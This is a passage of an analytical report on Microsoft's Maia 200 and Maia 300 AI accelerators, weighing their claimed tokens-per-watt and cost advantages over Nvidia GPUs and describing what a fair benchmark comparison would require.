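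| Maia 200's advantage per watt over B300 | By chip power | By rack power |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1.63 times | 1.4 times |
| FP8 arithmetic | 1.89 times | 1.6 times |
| FP4 arithmetic | 1.26 times | 1.07 times |

A best case of 1.7 is within this range, so the claim is believable, but the result depends heavily on the type of work. Meeting summaries are mostly prefill, and in FP8 Maia 200 could do them with much less energy than a GPU. If the GPU ran the same prefill in FP4, most of the advantage would disappear. Whether the comparison uses chip power or rack power matters almost as much, and Microsoft has not said which it used for the October figure.

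The June comparison is better documented. Microsoft AI named the model, MAI-Thinking-1, and the GPU system, the GB200, and counted power at the rack. The gain of just over 1.4 times is close to Maia 200's advantage in memory bandwidth per watt of rack power, as one would expect if decode took up most of the time. But the GB200 was already a generation old, and a comparison with the GB300 could have turned out differently.

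Saving energy reduces total cost by a smaller percentage, because the hardware costs money too. Suppose a GPU and its share of the rack cost $50,000, last five years and draw 2 kilowatts, with electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The hardware costs $10,000 a year and the electricity about $1,400. Using 41% less energy would reduce the total cost by only 5%. Tokens per watt matter more when a company can't get enough power for its data centers, because the same energy saving could let a site with a fixed supply produce up to 70% more tokens.

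### Maia 300's projected 40%

Microsoft's figure for Maia 300 is a forecast, since the first production systems are due in 2027. If it is right, one gigawatt of Maia 300 racks would produce as many tokens as 1.4 gigawatts of the GPU racks in the comparison.

Microsoft's forecast that Maia 300 will beat leading GPUs by a factor of 1.4 looks oddly low next to its other claims. According to Peddie, the company expects a Maia 300 rack to deliver more than 2.5 times the performance per watt of a Maia 200 rack. If Maia 200 beats leading GPUs by a factor of 1.7, Maia 300 should beat them by a factor of more than four. Even with the more cautious figure of 1.4 for Maia 200 from June, the factor for Maia 300 should be more than 3.5.

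The most obvious explanation is that Microsoft changed the GPU it was comparing Maia 200 with. By October, "leading" could have meant Rubin, and a 40% advantage over Rubin would be impressive.

The type of work could also explain it. Measured by rack power, Maia 300 has about 2.5 times the memory bandwidth per watt of a GB300 system. But its arithmetic is at most 36% faster than Maia 200's, so it would do only about 4% more FP4 arithmetic per watt than the GB300. A test with a lot of prefill could therefore show a gain near 40% even against the older Nvidia system. Microsoft's gain of 1.7 was also a best case, so it is a poor starting point for the multiplication.

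Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the name of the GPU system and a description of the work. They also can't add Microsoft's percentages together to estimate its savings over two generations.

### What counts as a token

InfoQ reported that practitioners had questioned the tokens-per-watt claim at the head of the October announcement. One of the measure's several weaknesses is that it depends on which tokens are counted. In the Copilot section's example, a programming agent writes 15,000 tokens during a task. Adding the new prompt tokens processed brings the total to about 59,000, and adding the prompt tokens whose keys and values are already in the cache brings it to 1.7 million. The task uses the same energy however the tokens are counted, so the reported tokens per watt could differ by a factor of more than 100. Cached tokens need very little work, so counting them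 makes a system look extremely efficient.

Tokens from different models aren't equivalent either. A model with 5 billion parameters can produce far more tokens per watt than one with a trillion, but it may need several attempts at a problem that the larger model solves on the first try. Microsoft has been replacing some OpenAI and Anthropic models in its products with its own. If it moved a feature to a smaller model and to Maia 200 at the same time, the chip would account for only part of the gain.

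*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) proposes dividing a model's accuracy by the power it uses, and compares accelerators by running identical models on them. A loss of accuracy therefore lowers the score. In an invented example, a low-precision version of a model produces 1.7 times as many tokens per watt, but solves 80% of its tasks instead of 90% and uses 20% more tokens per attempt. It solves only about 1.26 times as many tasks per unit of energy. A careful conversion to FP4 may lose almost no accuracy, but a count of tokens wouldn't show whether it had.

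Rani Borkar, who heads Azure's hardware group, told Reuters that Maia 300 was "delivering more intelligence for every watt, every dollar, and every byte of memory", but the figures Microsoft released with the announcement were about tokens.

On the January earnings call, Nadella named another measure as the key one, "tokens per watt per dollar". Taken literally, it doesn't work for a whole fleet. Two identical racks produce twice the tokens of one but also use twice the power and cost twice as much, so dividing by both halves the score. The measure makes sense only for a fixed unit, such as one chip or one rack. Nadella probably meant that Microsoft wants to improve both tokens per watt and tokens per dollar.

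### Results from outside Microsoft

The most detailed measurements of Maia 200 come from the people who built it. In *Join Microsoft as we share more on Maia 200*, Whalen (2026) announced a paper, "Maia: A Reticle-Scale AI Accelerator", for the February meeting of the International Solid-State Circuits Conference. The reticle is the stencil used to make chips, and its size limits the size of a single chip. Whalen described the accompanying talk as a 25-minute session on the chip's design and architecture. Papers like this give other engineers enough detail to judge whether a design is sound, but conference reviewers don't rerun the company's tests or inspect its costs.

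The later paper by Xu and colleagues reports the matrix multiplication timings described in the first section. They are useful because they include weak results, such as reaching only 56% of peak memory bandwidth, as well as strong ones. They include no cost comparison with a GPU.

Two public benchmarks would be better for comparing chips. MLPerf, run by the industry group MLCommons, sets the models and a minimum accuracy. One of its tests also limits how long users may wait, and companies can submit power measurements. Other companies can examine and challenge the results before publication. InferenceMAX, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, repeatedly runs open models on current hardware as the software improves. It plots the chips' total output against the speed each user gets, so a company can't choose a convenient batch size and hide the effect on users.

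None of the four savings figures in the table at the start of this section comes from either benchmark. An outside laboratory can't easily run its own tests, because it would need Microsoft's permission to use the chip. 3DTested calls a direct comparison between Maia 200 and Nvidia's best GPU "a fool's errand".

Microsoft's plan to make Maia the primary inference system for its own products is also evidence of savings, since the company knows its true costs and presumably expects to save money. This is stronger evidence than a percentage in a press release, because a mistake would cost Microsoft billions of dollars. But Microsoft also wants to depend less on Nvidia and negotiate prices from a stronger position, so it could reasonably build Maia chips even if they saved less than 30%.

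### Why accounts and prices reveal little

Lower costs should eventually raise Microsoft's profit margins or lower its prices, but Maia 200 is probably too small a part of the company's hardware for the effect to be visible. If it handled 2% of Microsoft's inference, a 23% saving on that share would reduce the total inference bill by less than half a percent.

Any of several much larger changes in the same year could explain a shift in Microsoft's profit margin. The 50% increase in throughput that Nadella reported would by itself cut the hardware cost of that Copilot work by a third. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, replaced some outside models and installed a great deal of new hardware, which it has to write off over several years.

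Prices are also a poor guide to the savings. Microsoft had not moved Foundry to Maia 200 by October, so earlier price changes there can't reflect savings from the chip. Companies pay for Microsoft 365 Copilot largely by subscription, so cheaper tokens would not automatically lower their bills. Even a price cut in 2027 could come from competition or a smaller model.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

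A fair test would run the same model on Maia 200 and on a named GPU system, with the same prompts, the same rules for reusing caches, and current, well-tuned software on both. If Microsoft's engineers spent months tuning the Maia version but used a standard GPU version without tuning it, the result would reflect their tuning as much as the chip.

Precision is harder to hold constant. Using the same number format on both systems isolates the effect of the hardware, but that format might not be the best one for both. The simplest solution is to run two tests, one with both systems using FP8 and one with each using the fastest format that keeps the quality of its answers above a set level. Testers would have to measure that quality on long tasks as well as short questions, since small errors can build up.

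The delays before the first token and between tokens must also be the same. In the trillion-weight example, one Maia 200 tray produces at most 2,100 tokens per second if each user gets a token every 20 milliseconds, and 8,300 if the interval rises to 31 milliseconds. A tester who allowed one system the longer interval could make it look about four times as productive as an identical system held to the shorter one. Chat, meeting summaries and agents have different requirements, so each would need its own test.

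Power should be measured for the whole rack, including switches, host processors and cooling equipment, while the system is doing the work. A chip's rated power leaves out the rest of the rack and may be higher than what the chip actually draws, especially during decode. A cost comparison would also need the hardware's purchase price, its expected lifetime, the share of time it is busy and the price of electricity.

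Microsoft AI's June comparison meets several of these conditions, since it used one model, a named Nvidia system and equal rack power. To complete the comparison, Microsoft would have to publish the number formats, prompt lengths, delays and accuracy for both systems, and repeat the test against the GB300 or Rubin.
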